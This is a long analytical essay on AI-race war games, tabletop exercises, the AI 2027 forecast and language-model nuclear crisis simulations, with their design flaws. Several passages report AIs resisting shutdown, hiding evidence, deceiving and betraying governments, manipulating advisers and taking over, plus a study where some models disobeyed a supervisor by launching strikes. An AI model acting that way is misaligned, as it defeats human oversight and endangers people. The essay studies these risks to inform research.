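The following playthrough is a composite of moves that Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe as common or use as examples.

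In the first turn, Alphabet and Tencent hire researchers and focus on new capabilities. The American government uses its two actions on disinformation and the next election. China secretly breaks into Alphabet's networks. Because every team has already committed to its moves, the Americans can't respond until the next turn, and then only if they have noticed the break-in.

In the second turn, Alphabet announces a breakthrough, and Tencent keeps up using stolen research. The American government partners with Alphabet. China and Tencent, whose players have planned their moves together from the start, invest in making chips. An election then brings the other American party to power, and the new president drops the last president's understanding with China.

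In the third turn, China blockades Taiwan's chip exports. Alphabet slows down but carries on. The American response stops short of war, but it destroys most of the remaining trust between the two governments.

By the fourth turn, global stability has fallen to 2. Chinese spies report that Alphabet is about to reach the top level and has put off most of its safety work. The teams hurriedly draft a treaty to slow down, with only weak checks on compliance. The facilitator asks each team privately whether it will comply, and Alphabet decides to continue in secret.

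China finds out and joins Tencent in a cyber operation to stop Alphabet or take its system. The attack succeeds on a dice roll, and the attackers get a copy of the system. Both sides can now deploy, and neither is willing to wait because the other might deploy first. Each side rolls dice to determine whether its system is safe. Alphabet's system passes but Tencent's fails, and the facilitator describes a catastrophe.

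China attacked to protect itself from one dangerous system, but by stealing Alphabet's work it left the world with two. If each system had an independent 80 percent chance of being safe (an invented figure), the theft lowered the chance of a good outcome from 80 percent to 64 percent. Destroying Alphabet's work would have avoided this, but stealing a copy is often easier than destroying every copy.

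### The AI Futures Project's exercise

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, runs an exercise that begins much closer to the breakthrough. In an early version, an American company had just built AI that could outperform any human programmer, and China had stolen its weights. *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, from the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance, describes a version that starts in January 2028 with an AI that works like a remote employee. Players take roles such as the American government, China, the press, and the leaders and safety team of the top AI company, and play through the events that follow month by month.

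One player also acts for the AI. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Adler describes playing this role in a session with about a dozen people, where each 30-minute round stood for a few months. He rolled dice to determine the AI's values, which made it not malicious but willing to choose its own survival over the good of humanity if it could not have both. Its abilities, including the ability to train better AI, increased every round.

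Two other sessions show how much can depend on which government is cautious. In one, the American president was far more worried about AI and far more competent than the players expected a real president to be. The United States led an international agreement to pause, and the humans won easily. China had good reason to accept almost any deal that gave it a share of the benefits, because otherwise it would probably have lost the race.

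In the other session, China was the worried and competent government. It regarded both human extinction and American dominance as unacceptable and wanted a pause, but the United States was ahead and uninterested, and China had little to offer in exchange. It couldn't even win the support of an economic partner such as Brazil, which was afraid to oppose Washington. Conventional missile strikes destroyed data centres that held much of the world's computing power. This made Taiwan even more important, because a month of its chip production now equalled a larger share of the computing power that remained.

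The AIs won this session easily. They had learned to influence the people who relied on them for advice, and they exploited every conflict between humans. In its safety testing, the leading company had looked for outrageous behaviour and missed an AI that wanted power but respected some ethical limits.

Two sessions with different players can't establish a rule, but the contrast fits Roussel and colleagues' model of a moratorium, in which both the frontrunner and the laggard must consent to a pause. State A is in the position of the cautious China. It is behind and has little time, and State B may see no reason to stop. One person involved in that session thought China could have done better by pressing for a deal early and more boldly, but the story started about nine months before superintelligence, and State A has less than a quarter of that time.

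### What *AI 2027* forecasts

About 25 of these exercises took place before the group published its best-known work, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a forecast written as a month-by-month story about a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. The exercises informed the forecast, along with extrapolated trends and comments from more than 100 people, but the writers chose its events themselves rather than taking them from a game. They discarded a complete first version, and added a second ending to show a more hopeful outcome as well. In November 2025 they explained that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AGI at the time of publication, and that their median forecasts were somewhat later.

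In *AI 2027*, the theft of model weights begins the open confrontation. In mid-2026, Chinese leaders believe they can steal OpenBrain's weights perhaps only once, because the company will notice and improve its security. They must decide whether to take the current model, Agent-1, or wait for a better one and risk being locked out. In February 2027, spies and hackers take Agent-2, which can triple the speed of OpenBrain's progress on algorithms. An AI that monitors the company's network traffic detects the transfer too late to stop it.

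The president retaliates with cyberattacks on DeepCent, but they do little immediate damage. China has already moved 40 percent of its AI computing power into a single protected zone and disconnected it from outside networks. Both countries then move forces around Taiwan, while DeepCent works to get the stolen model running. This gives little support to the hope that a first, limited act of sabotage would make a rival back down. The Americans raise tensions without slowing China much, because the protection that Hendrycks and Khoja would treat as a warning sign limits the damage.

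Scott Alexander, one of the forecast's writers, argues in *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that hacking will be one of the first AI skills to matter between states, and that governments will come under intense pressure to step in. American officials in the story care most about Agent-2's cyberwarfare abilities. Later in 2027, they prepare plans for physical attacks on Chinese data centres. Chinese leaders have meanwhile considered a blockade or invasion of Taiwan. Neither side carries out these attacks.

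Both endings include a deal between the United States and China, and in both the AIs do much of the real negotiating. In the "race" ending, the governments agree to replace their separate systems with a jointly designed one meant to protect both countries' interests. It serves the AIs instead, and they eventually kill humanity. In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain shuts down a model it can't trust and builds a safer one. China's AI then secretly betrays its own government in the negotiations. In both endings, a treaty that looks like the end of the standoff is reliable only if the AIs that help write and enforce it are.

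The AI Futures Project's later story, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), describes a different kind of theft, in which an OpenBrain AI that expects the company to shut it down helps Chinese hackers copy it and hides the evidence. American intelligence sees only that DeepCent's AI has improved enormously in less than two months. The US government doesn't know that the improvement came from American industry, and the president responds by pushing the American project forward. Shortly before this, the United States had seriously considered a pause with China, but it still lacked mature technology for checking that neither side was using large data centres for AI research.

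### Games built around a foreign breakthrough

RAND's Breakwater, from April 2026, is closer to State A's problem than either of these games. RAND designed it for two players, to study preventive attack under uncertainty. A two-player game can tie the decision to attack more closely to what one player believes about the other, whereas in a game with four or more teams an attack may result from an alliance, a company's secret project or a quarrel over Taiwan. A two-player game could test, for example, how sure players need to be before they attack, and whether they would act on a warning with a 17 percent chance of being right.

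The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* describes another simulation, about AGI in China. Some participants played U.S. agencies such as the CIA and the State Department, while others played foreign governments, including China's. They had to judge incomplete intelligence, agree on a proportionate response and find ways to contain the danger. This design includes disagreements within State A's government, which a game with one player per country leaves out.

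### How the games ended

There are no published figures for comparing how often each game ends in attack, agreement or loss of control, but accounts of the games show which outcomes were common. This section also includes the two endings of *AI 2027* as forecasts.

| | Attacks | Agreement | Ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Rising, 43 games | By the side in second place in quite a few games, with nuclear weapons used in a few | In a few games, usually with at least one defection | Nearly always depends on dice |
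| AI Futures, cautious American president | Not reported | A pause led by the United States | Humans win |
| AI Futures, cautious China | Missile strikes on data centres | China seeks a pause and fails | AIs win |
| *AI 2027*, "race" ending | Cyberattacks, with strikes planned but not carried out | A treaty that the AIs negotiate | AIs kill humanity |
| *AI 2027*, "slowdown" ending | Cyberattacks, with strikes planned but not carried out | A treaty that the AIs negotiate | Humans survive |

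In Intelligence Rising, a team occasionally gained such an advantage in cyber power that the game ended before anyone built radically transformative AI. More often, several teams reached the top level in the last turn. Each then rolled separately for safety, and one failure spoiled the ending for everybody. If each system had an 80 percent chance of being safe, three of them would all be safe only 51 percent of the time. This rule makes coordination valuable almost by definition, since a single reckless team can undo the work of the others.

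The last turn also encourages attacks. A team that breaks a treaty or strikes a rival at the end of the game doesn't face the consequences over the following ten years, so players are in something like the final round of Root's model, where neither side has a reason to cooperate. A real government would expect to deal with its rival afterwards, unless it believed that the breakthrough would end the rivalry for good. State A's leaders might believe that, which would make the end of a game a better guide to their behaviour than in most crises.

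Loss of control has a different cause in each game. In Intelligence Rising, it results mainly from a bad dice roll, with odds that depend partly on how much safety research the players have done. In the AI Futures exercise, the person playing the AI tries to cause or prevent it, depending on the values assigned by dice, and can bargain, lie and set the other players against each other. Conflict between governments is therefore more dangerous in the AI Futures exercise, because the AI can exploit it.

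Both games also assume fast progress. The designers of Intelligence Rising made AI advance faster than they expected so that players would take the possibility seriously, and were dismayed when real AI progress matched the game's pace more closely than it matched their forecasts. But the game's technology tree leads to a decisive final level, which leaves little room for the gradual progress that Mazarr expects.

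Turn length matters more for State A than any of these rules. State A's eight-week crisis would fit inside one two-year turn of Intelligence Rising, or one round of the session that Adler describes. A team can choose to warn, negotiate or sabotage in that turn, but it can't warn in the third week, wait for an answer and decide in the seventh whether to sabotage. Even the newer month-by-month version of the AI Futures exercise would give State A only about two rounds. Players who attack in these games may do so partly because the rules leave no time to find out whether a warning has worked.

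## Controlled experiments with human and AI players

An attack in a complicated game can have several causes, which a controlled experiment can separate. Researchers write one crisis scenario, prepare versions that differ in a single fact, and randomly assign players to them. Random assignment should spread hawks and doves fairly evenly across the groups, so if one group attacks much more often, the changed fact is the likely reason. The experiment needs many players because, when groups are small, chance can easily put most of the hawks in one of them.

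### Uncertainty about a rival's military AI

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran such an experiment in 2023 and described it in *Algorithmic Stability*. Twenty-nine players, each with more than ten years of national security experience, made decisions for Green State during a crisis between its small ally and Purple State. Green State and Purple State both had nuclear weapons that could survive a first strike. Two groups of players faced the same Purple State military AI. One group received an intelligence estimate of the AI, while the other knew that it existed but not how Purple State used it. Purple State's moves followed a script that grew more violent over three rounds.

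In the first round, before any fighting, players picked three responses from a menu of 24. The average severity of their choices did not differ significantly between the groups. But 60 percent of the uninformed group's choices were mid-level moves that would test Purple State, compared with 36 percent of the informed group's.

By the third round, Purple State had bombed Green State's airfields and early-warning radars and was threatening to use nuclear weapons. Informed players tended to respond with limited strikes. Uninformed players chose heavier conventional strikes, arguing that a strong response would prevent escalation. Both groups gave similar estimates of the nuclear risk.

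This is weak evidence that uncertainty leads to escalation. CSIS made about six comparisons and found one significant difference. If the comparisons were independent and each had a 5 percent chance of a false positive, there would be a 26 percent chance of at least one false positive. Players also discussed the crisis within their groups, so one persuasive player could have influenced many of the choices. If the result holds up, State B's secrecy about its AI would matter more after the two governments had begun exchanging attacks than while they were still talking.

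### Experts and language models in the same crisis

A larger experiment at Stanford University and its Hoover Institution compared people with language models. The human games ran from August 2023 to November 2024 (Schneider, Lamparth and Trinkunas, *AI GONE AWRY Game*). *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) reports on 214 national security experts in 48 teams, who advised an American president in a fictional crisis set in 2026.

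In the game's scenario, a US carrier group faced a crowd of Chinese militia boats near the Taiwan Strait, and each team recommended how far the Navy could rely on a new AI-enabled weapon. The researchers randomly varied the weapon's accuracy and the crew's training. The second move began after the president had used the weapon, regardless of the team's advice, and a misfire had caused Chinese casualties. The researchers also randomly varied whether China then wanted to escalate or preserve the status quo.

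China's attitude had a detectable effect on the experts' choices, but the weapon's accuracy and the crew's training did not. State A's officials might likewise pay more attention to how State B responds to a warning than to the technical details of State B's project. However, an intelligence explosion would matter much more than the accuracy of one weapon, and an experiment with 48 teams could detect only fairly large effects.

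The researchers then had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, all now old models, simulate whole teams of advisers in the same crisis. China's attitude also affected the models' choices. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. GPT-4 did so for ten and GPT-4o for nine, so the newer models were less like the experts by this measure. All three were more inclined than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more willing to use the AI weapon for automated targeting.

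The president's instructions listed three priorities: protecting American lives, limiting damage to the carrier group and avoiding escalation. Surprisingly, GPT-3.5 became more likely to recommend firing on the Chinese boats when the researchers added these priorities to the briefing.

The simulated advisers also rarely disagreed, which Lamparth and colleagues call a "farcical harmony". Describing every adviser as a strict pacifist, or every one as an aggressive sociopath, made no significant difference to the models' choices, so State A could not have used these models to learn how a cautious leadership in State B would behave differently from a reckless one.

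### Nuclear crises played by AI

Concern about escalation by language models began with a 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues, in which models ran fictional countries. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), all of the models escalated at first, but peaceful actions remained more common and nuclear attacks were rare. In a 2025 study of 12 newer models, some disobeyed a supervisor by launching nuclear strikes.

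The best-known recent study is *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), from King's College London. In it, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War rivals. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, making 21 games and 329 turns. In every turn, each side assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement.

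Players chose from 30 actions, described only in words. Payne gave each action a value, from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. He counted anything at 450 or above as "tactical use" of nuclear weapons. By that count, at least one side used them in 95 percent of the games, or 20 of 21. The figures for each model are lower, because a game counts if either side crossed the line:

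| Highest level reached | Claude | Gemini | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Tactical use" (450 or above) | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Strategic nuclear threat (850 or above) | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war (1,000) | 0% | 7% | 14% |

The label "tactical use" is misleading because two of the actions above 450 are threats to destroy cities, so a model could be counted without firing a nuclear weapon. The count also includes accidents. Once a side chose any nuclear action, even announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons, there was a 5 to 15 percent chance that the game would replace its choice with a more severe one. GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, both times because the accident rule raised a lesser action to the maximum. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, and it did so once.

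The forum essay *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* objects that accidents could only make a move more violent. It adds that even the most aggressive model made moves at 450 or above in at most 11 percent of its turns. The 95 percent figure is therefore correct by Payne's definition but is weak evidence of how often the models deliberately chose to use nuclear weapons. The headline of King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) adds to the confusion by applying the same percentage to signalling, which includes mere announcements.

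Two other results are more directly relevant to State A. No model ever chose any of the eight concessions on the list, even when it was losing. Players also learned when their own escalation had been accidental, but none of them explained this to the opponent. If State A's sabotage spread by mistake to a hospital or a military network, a government following such a model's advice might say nothing and let State B assume the spread was deliberate.

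### What a deadline does

Nine of Payne's games were open-ended, with only a 40-turn limit, and 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns. GPT-5.2 reached the 450 level in 17 percent of its open-ended games and in all of its deadline games. It lost every open-ended game against another model but won three-quarters of its deadline games. In one deadline game, it was behind on the final turn and reasoned that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but that the alternative was "certain strategic defeat".

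Payne acknowledges that he did not vary the deadline separately. The games with deadlines also had different stories, several of them more frightening. In one, the enemy was about to launch a massive nuclear strike and whoever struck first would probably survive. In another, defeat would mean the end of the regime and players were told to consider all options. The change in GPT-5.2's behaviour could therefore come from the deadline, the stories or both. If the deadline caused it, the result could be an important warning, because State A has a deadline too.

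The first-strike scenario is the closest to State A's crisis because it begins with an intelligence report. In one game, Gemini launched an all-out attack by the fourth turn. In another, Claude began cautiously, pointing out that the intelligence had significant gaps and that acting on it could start the feared war. State A's human advisers could also split between attacking early and proceeding cautiously.

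### Three explanations for the escalation

Payne suspects that training teaches some models a preference for restraint, which enough pressure can overcome. In April 2026, Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment and Andrew Reddie of the University of California, Berkeley, published a critique, *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, on the website War on the Rocks. They call it a category error to treat games between AI models as war games, which exist to study human judgement. They argue that games between models provide evidence about the models and very little about how people would conduct a nuclear crisis.

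Panda and Reddie also think the escalation was predictable. Models learn strategy from published writing, which covers threats and resolve much more than backing down or accepting defeat. Governments also exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons in public, because deterrence depends on it, and keep their doubts to private meetings that no model has been trained on. This explanation is plausible, but Panda and Reddie did not test it.

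A simpler explanation is that the rules of Payne's game rewarded escalation. The side that chose the more severe action usually gained territory, and territory decided the winner. In League and Dawson's game, described in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026), AI players ran two nuclear powers with a border dispute. The players avoided war even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only when the researchers told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and let players write their own moves instead of choosing from a menu, so they can't yet say why their results differed from Payne's. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* reports AI simulations in which nuclear use usually stayed limited and the most common endings were stalemates, pauses and hard bargaining.

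*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger study that changed one thing at a time. It tested eight models on 151 expert-written scenarios, in thousands of variants. In the 76 escalation scenarios, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8 to 23 percent of answers, but chose to use them in less than 2 percent. Adding sentences that said the state's survival was at risk and mentioned a strategic nuclear strike significantly raised the rate of nuclear choices for three of the eight models. The largest increase was about 8 percentage points, and GPT-5.2's was about 4.

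That effect is small compared with the change in GPT-5.2's behaviour in Payne's deadline games. The comparison is imperfect, because a threat to survival differs from a deadline and a single question puts less pressure on a model than a long game it is losing. Even so, it supports League and Dawson's suspicion that the game itself produced much of the escalation.

### When a government asks a model for advice

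Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said humans will keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. But officials may still ask AI what a report means or what their options are, especially with only weeks to decide. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) reports that the US military used Claude in the January raid to seize Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, and that xAI agreed to let the military use its Grok model in classified systems.

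Inconsistency may be a bigger problem for such advice than aggression. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, and in the escalation scenarios a model gave the same answer all five times in only 43 percent of cases. In 24 percent, it recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An official who asked only once might not suspect that the next answer could be very different. Models were also about three times as likely to choose a nuclear option when advising North Korea as when advising the United States, which may partly reflect real differences in nuclear policy.

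The wording of the request could also matter. If State A's officials asked a model how to stop State B's project within eight weeks, they would give it a fixed objective and a deadline, the two conditions under which the models in these games escalated most. Asking how State B would probably respond to each option might produce safer advice, though nobody has tested this. A panel of simulated advisers that always agreed would be especially harmful if State A had skipped a second opinion from human experts to save time.

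These results do not predict what human leaders would do, and the 95 percent figure is not an estimate of the chance that State A's leaders would attack. Payne suggests that the models may treat nuclear weapons lightly because they do not feel the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962.

### An experiment on State A's crisis

None of these experiments included a rival close to an intelligence explosion. The AI in the CSIS and Stanford scenarios was a military tool that already existed, and Payne's crises were about territory, minerals, alliances and survival.

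An experiment could give every team the same report on State B's project except for two facts assigned at random: whether the intelligence explosion was eight weeks or a year away, and whether State B offered or refused an inspection. State B's later moves would follow a script, as Purple State's did. Before choosing a response, each team would write down how likely it thought the explosion was, whether success would be decisive, and whether State B would exploit it. Researchers could then see whether a short deadline changed what teams believed or only what they were willing to do. RAND's participants disagreed about timing partly because they defined AGI differently, so all teams would need the same definition of an intelligence explosion.

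The researchers should decide in advance that their main comparison will be the share of teams that recommend sabotage or attack. Suppose the true figures were 20 percent with a year to go and 50 percent with eight weeks. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference, the experiment would need about 39 teams for each deadline, or 78 in all. If the teams were the same size as the Stanford teams, that would require about 350 experts.

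AI models could play the same versions hundreds of times at little cost. League and Dawson propose a study of this kind on the causes of escalation, using one fixed version of one model. Some players would receive a goal while others set their own, and some would choose moves from a menu while others wrote their own. The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* (2025) proposes using experimental war games to study AI's effect on nuclear crises. Researchers could do this by giving half of the human teams an AI adviser. If the teams with an adviser chose sabotage more often, governments would have a reason to restrict such advice before a real crisis.

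## What war games can and cannot tell us about real governments

An experiment with 78 teams of experts could show that an eight-week deadline makes players more willing to sabotage a rival, but not that it would have the same effect on a president. In *Wargaming for International Relations research*, Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider (2022) argue for using games as evidence about real decisions. They define a war game as having human players, an immersive scenario, rules, and outcomes that depend on what the players do. Payne's contests between language models fall outside this definition. RAND's Day After exercises meet it only partly, because RAND writes the second turn in advance.

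Lin-Greenberg and his co-authors think that people behave more naturally in a game than in a survey, because they must deal with other players and the results of their own choices. Tecott (2022), in *Article Review 157*, replies that a game can be more realistic than a survey and still not be realistic enough. She would use games only where evidence from real events is scarce. A crisis over an intelligence explosion meets that condition, since none has happened.

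### Players who are not leaders

Few players have advised a president, and those who have may not be typical. Predd and colleagues say that RAND invited officials whose jobs involved AI policy, others who had shown an interest in it, and people whom AI policy experts recommended. A real cabinet would include members who had hardly thought about AGI. They might dismiss a warning that RAND's players took seriously, or panic at it.

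Experience seems to matter in decisions about nuclear weapons. *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (Pauly, 2018) studied the records of American games in which senior officials faced a possible nuclear war and held back. According to *Article Review 120* (Ludvik, 2019), the records cover 26 games from 1958 to 1972. Players mentioned fear of retaliation in twelve of them, doubts about the weapons' usefulness in nine and damage to reputation in eight, but ethics in only three. Stanford students who played similar games in the 1960s were much less cautious.

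Ludvik questions about a quarter of Pauly's decisions on how to classify the players' reasons. He also points out that the players' restraint means little if the scenario gave nobody much reason to use nuclear weapons, and the published description of one game is just "Poland crisis". State B's arsenal would give State A's officials the same fear of retaliation. But they would also believe that they could lose their own deterrent by waiting, a motive to act that the Cold War players may have lacked.

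Surveys suggest a smaller gap between officials and everyone else. The political scientist Joshua Kertzer compared experiments run on both political elites and ordinary citizens, and the two groups responded significantly differently in only 19 of 162 comparisons. Guntermann and Lenz (2022), in *Replication of "Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior" by Joshua Kertzer*, found that this result survived many checks. But they also found that only 28 of the experimental changes had significantly affected the public, and only 30 had affected the elites. This weakens the result, because even very different groups will respond alike to a change that affects neither of them.

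Peez's *Elite-Public Gaps on Salient Foreign Policy Issues* asked 253 US executive staffers and about 1,000 members of the public whether to increase sanctions on Russia. Support was 68 percent among the staffers and 55 percent among the public. Hearing that 80 percent of Americans favoured more sanctions raised support by about 16 points among the public but only 8 among the staffers. The gaps shrank when Peez compared staffers with citizens of similar backgrounds. Educated volunteers may therefore be a fair substitute for officials in studies of policy opinions, though they are a riskier one in studies of decisions to start a war.

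### Americans playing China

Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge that their sample of experts leaned towards the United States. Games with rival teams have a harder problem, because someone has to play the Chinese government. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that even Americans had trouble switching quickly between playing presidents of different parties. They would presumably find it harder to reason like members of China's Politburo.

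If an American playing State B backs down after a limited cyberattack, the game has recorded an American's guess about how State B would respond. Facilitators can give the player better briefing papers, but an American specialist probably wrote them. If the whole profession shares a mistake, it will appear in every run, and more runs will only make it look better established.

### How a scenario builds in its result

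Suppose a game's rules give the first team to reach AGI 100 points. State A has a 20 percent chance of being first if it waits. An attack raises that chance to 50 percent but costs 15 points. State A's best move then depends on what the rules give to the team that comes second:

| Points for coming second | Expected score from waiting | Expected score from attacking |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 35 |
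| 50 | 60 | 60 |
| 70 | 76 | 70 |

A sensible player attacks if the winner takes everything, but waits if second place is worth 70 points. If a designer chose winner-takes-all scoring and then reported that AI races lead to war, that finding would only reflect the scoring. Designers can't look up the real value of coming second, because it is one of the main things Fearon and Aschenbrenner disagree about.

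Scenarios also assume that AGI is possible and near. Participants in Two Moonshots can doubt the American company's claim to have reached AGI, but they know that RAND did not design the game around a false alarm. Real officials receive many warnings that turn out to be wrong. Such a game can therefore suggest what a government would do once it believed a warning, but it is much weaker evidence of whether the government would believe it.

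War game results can vary widely with the people involved. In the 1950s, mathematicians and social scientists at RAND both used early political-military games to study nuclear weapons. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021) reports that the mathematicians were quick to launch, while the social scientists held back.

A war game's result is more convincing when the game was designed to encourage the opposite. The designers of DETEX, one of the games Pauly studied, tried to make small nuclear weapons as attractive and safe to use as possible, yet the American team still saw no way for the weapons to deter further attack. Similarly, a team that waited in a winner-takes-all game would be more informative than one that attacked.

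### Umpires, clocks and imaginary deaths

Umpires also have to decide whether an attack works. Tecott warns that they often do this in a hurry and without explaining themselves, and that they sometimes push a game in the direction they want. The temptation to do so is greater when a game is meant to teach as well as to investigate. Intelligence Rising was designed both to explore possible futures and to make players more aware of catastrophic risks from AI. An umpire who wants to raise awareness might rule that a risky cyberattack fails because the failure makes a better lesson.

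A game's schedule can force decisions that a government could postpone. Marine Corps University ran a four-day game about a Russian invasion of Ukraine in the two weeks before the real invasion. War on the Rocks' *The Wargame Before the War* describes how the Russian team wanted to bomb for longer before sending in ground troops, but launched the ground attack early because the game was running out of time. A two-hour exercise about State A has the same bias, because the players have to recommend something before it ends.

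Players in a war game also know that nobody will die. In the 1983 American exercise Proud Prophet, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger secretly made the decisions for the American side through a stand-in, and ended by ordering massive nuclear strikes. In a real war, half a billion people would have died. Weinberger might have hesitated longer over a real order. But John McNaughton, a Pentagon official who had played in games designed by Thomas Schelling, remarked during the Cuban missile crisis that it "sure demonstrates how realistic Schelling's games are". His remark is good evidence that the arguments in the crisis felt familiar from the games, but weaker evidence that officials would make the same choices in both.

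### Few runs and missing results

Long games with senior players are expensive, so designers often run them only a few times. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Nuclear War Games* (2024) discusses a game about a war between the United States and China that ended in general nuclear war in 3 of 15 runs. If the true rate is 20 percent, a researcher who ran the game once would have an 80 percent chance of seeing no general nuclear war. Even with 15 runs, the 95 percent confidence interval is about 4 to 48 percent, assuming the runs were independent and alike.

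The public may also see an unrepresentative selection of results. PolicyEd's *Shall We Play a Game?* (2023) points out that organisations have changed the rules of games to get the outcome they wanted, and leaked results that helped their cause. Secrecy has a similar effect. The Pentagon has released its report on Proud Prophet, but blacked out so much that the official findings are missing.

Players who write about AI war games can unintentionally mislead readers about how often the games end in an attack. If 20 of 100 sessions end in an attack, and players publish accounts of half of those and a tenth of the rest, readers will find ten accounts of attacks and eight of other outcomes. They could easily conclude that most games end in an attack.

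### How past games compare with events

The Sigma games, which the Pentagon ran from 1962 to 1967, are the usual example of a successful forecast. The players included the national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, and the Air Force general Curtis LeMay. *The Wargames That Prophesized America's Defeat in Vietnam* (Schneider and Ganz, 2024) reports that in the games, bombing repeatedly failed to defeat the Vietnamese communists and the war became long and costly, even when the organisers changed the players, scenario and rules. *1964 U.S. War Game an Accurate Forecast of Failure in Vietnam* (Kempster, 1985) describes a game in which a team under General Earle Wheeler played North Vietnam and answered American bombing by sending more troops south.

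The Hoover Institution credits the Sigma games with anticipating when the United States would start bombing and when it would land Marines at Da Nang, and with anticipating that it might need 500,000 troops. But Sigma is famous because it was right, so a fair score would also have to include games from the same years that were wrong. The dates could have been lucky guesses, so the agreement between runs is better evidence.

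The accuracy of Proud Prophet is harder to judge because the war it simulated never happened. The game began with a Soviet biological attack on Bonn, which NATO took four days to trace. Fighting spread along the German border, and the Soviet side used chemical weapons. When Soviet forces began to break through, Weinberger authorised the use of small nuclear artillery shells. War Room's *Chinese Nuclear Strategy* describes how the two sides then moved from limited strikes to attacks that left Western Europe and Poland in ruins. Throughout, they explained their actions to each other over a hotline, but neither believed the other. State A and State B could also disbelieve each other if they opened their first channel during a crisis.

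American planners had assumed that the Soviet Union would accept a ceasefire after a limited nuclear strike. In the game, the Soviet side retaliated massively, which War Room takes as a sign that the Americans had misunderstood Soviet doctrine. That inference is weak, because Americans also played the Soviet side, using Soviet war plans as American experts understood them. The game still showed how much American strategy depended on one untested assumption. Afterwards, Weinberger and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff rejected both early use of nuclear weapons and launching on warning of an attack.

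Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 allowed a more direct comparison. RAND had spent eight years running games that involved Russia, mostly about an attack on the Baltic states. *Revisiting RAND's Russia Wargames After the Invasion of Ukraine* (Gentile, Jackson and colleagues, 2023) found that Russian forces had often done well in the games but performed poorly in Ukraine, where they had supply problems almost from the start and were worse trained and equipped than expected. The games had assumed that Russia would prepare seriously for a war with NATO, but it expected Ukraine to collapse and had not prepared for determined resistance. A war in the Baltics would be different, so this does not prove the games wrong, but it raises doubts about whether Russia could sustain a rapid advance there.

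The Marine Corps players did better on the ground war. After five days, the real Russian troops were close to where the game had put them, especially in the south. But the game's Russian team destroyed almost all of Ukraine's air force by the third day, while the real air force was still flying about 30 missions a day on the fifth. The game also left out international politics, and its players could not anticipate the effect of President Zelensky's leadership on Ukrainian morale.

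War game designers misjudged the Russian military even though analysts had studied it for decades and watched it fight in Syria. Designers of games about AI have no earlier cases to draw on, so they have to guess how long an intelligence explosion would last and how much delay sabotage would cause. Results that depend on those guesses deserve the least trust. Heath (2023), in *Wargames Can't Tell Us How to Deter a Chinese Attack on Taiwan*, adds that analysts should not reuse a game about combat to study deterrence or escalation, because political questions need different information. A game that carefully models attacks on data centres may therefore be a poor way to study whether threatening such attacks would deter a rival.

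### What practitioners claim for games

Many people who run war games do not claim to predict anything. Panda and Reddie value the reasons behind players' decisions, such as which intelligence they ignored or whether working in a team made them more aggressive. They consider the discussion after a game essential because it lets players explain what they were thinking. Tecott finds the modesty about prediction a little puzzling, since learning what causes decisions should also make people better at predicting them.

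Both views make sense if some claims need more evidence than others. One run of a war game is enough to reveal a missing plan, but a researcher would need many runs, realistic players and a defensible scenario to say that governments would attack in a third of such crises.

Games can also reveal options that players overlooked. In the Marine Corps game, the Ukrainian commander sent troops out of Kharkiv to counterattack and lost a brigade. The players decided afterwards that the troops should have stayed to defend the city, which is what Ukraine appears to have done in the real war. It is also much better to discover a disagreement over definitions, like the one about AGI in the Day After exercises, in a game than in the first of State A's eight weeks.

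A war game may give a useful warning without changing policy. The Sigma games made CIA director John McCone and Undersecretary of State George Ball less confident in bombing, and Ball asked his superior why the government was considering air attacks that had just failed in a game. But LeMay complained that the games gave airpower too little weight, and Defense Secretary Robert McNamara also dismissed them. Schneider and Ganz have found no evidence that the results got past McNamara to President Johnson, although the official who ran the 1964 study believed that Johnson had probably read it. That official said policymakers went ahead because they thought they had no alternative. State A's leaders might likewise say they have no alternative to sabotage.

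### Better designs

Researchers should preregister their war games, which means publishing their question, rules and definition of an attack before the first run. They could not decide afterwards whether a threat counts as nuclear use, an ambiguity that made Payne's figures easy to misread. Two people should also classify the players' reasons independently, to avoid disputes like the one over Pauly's records.

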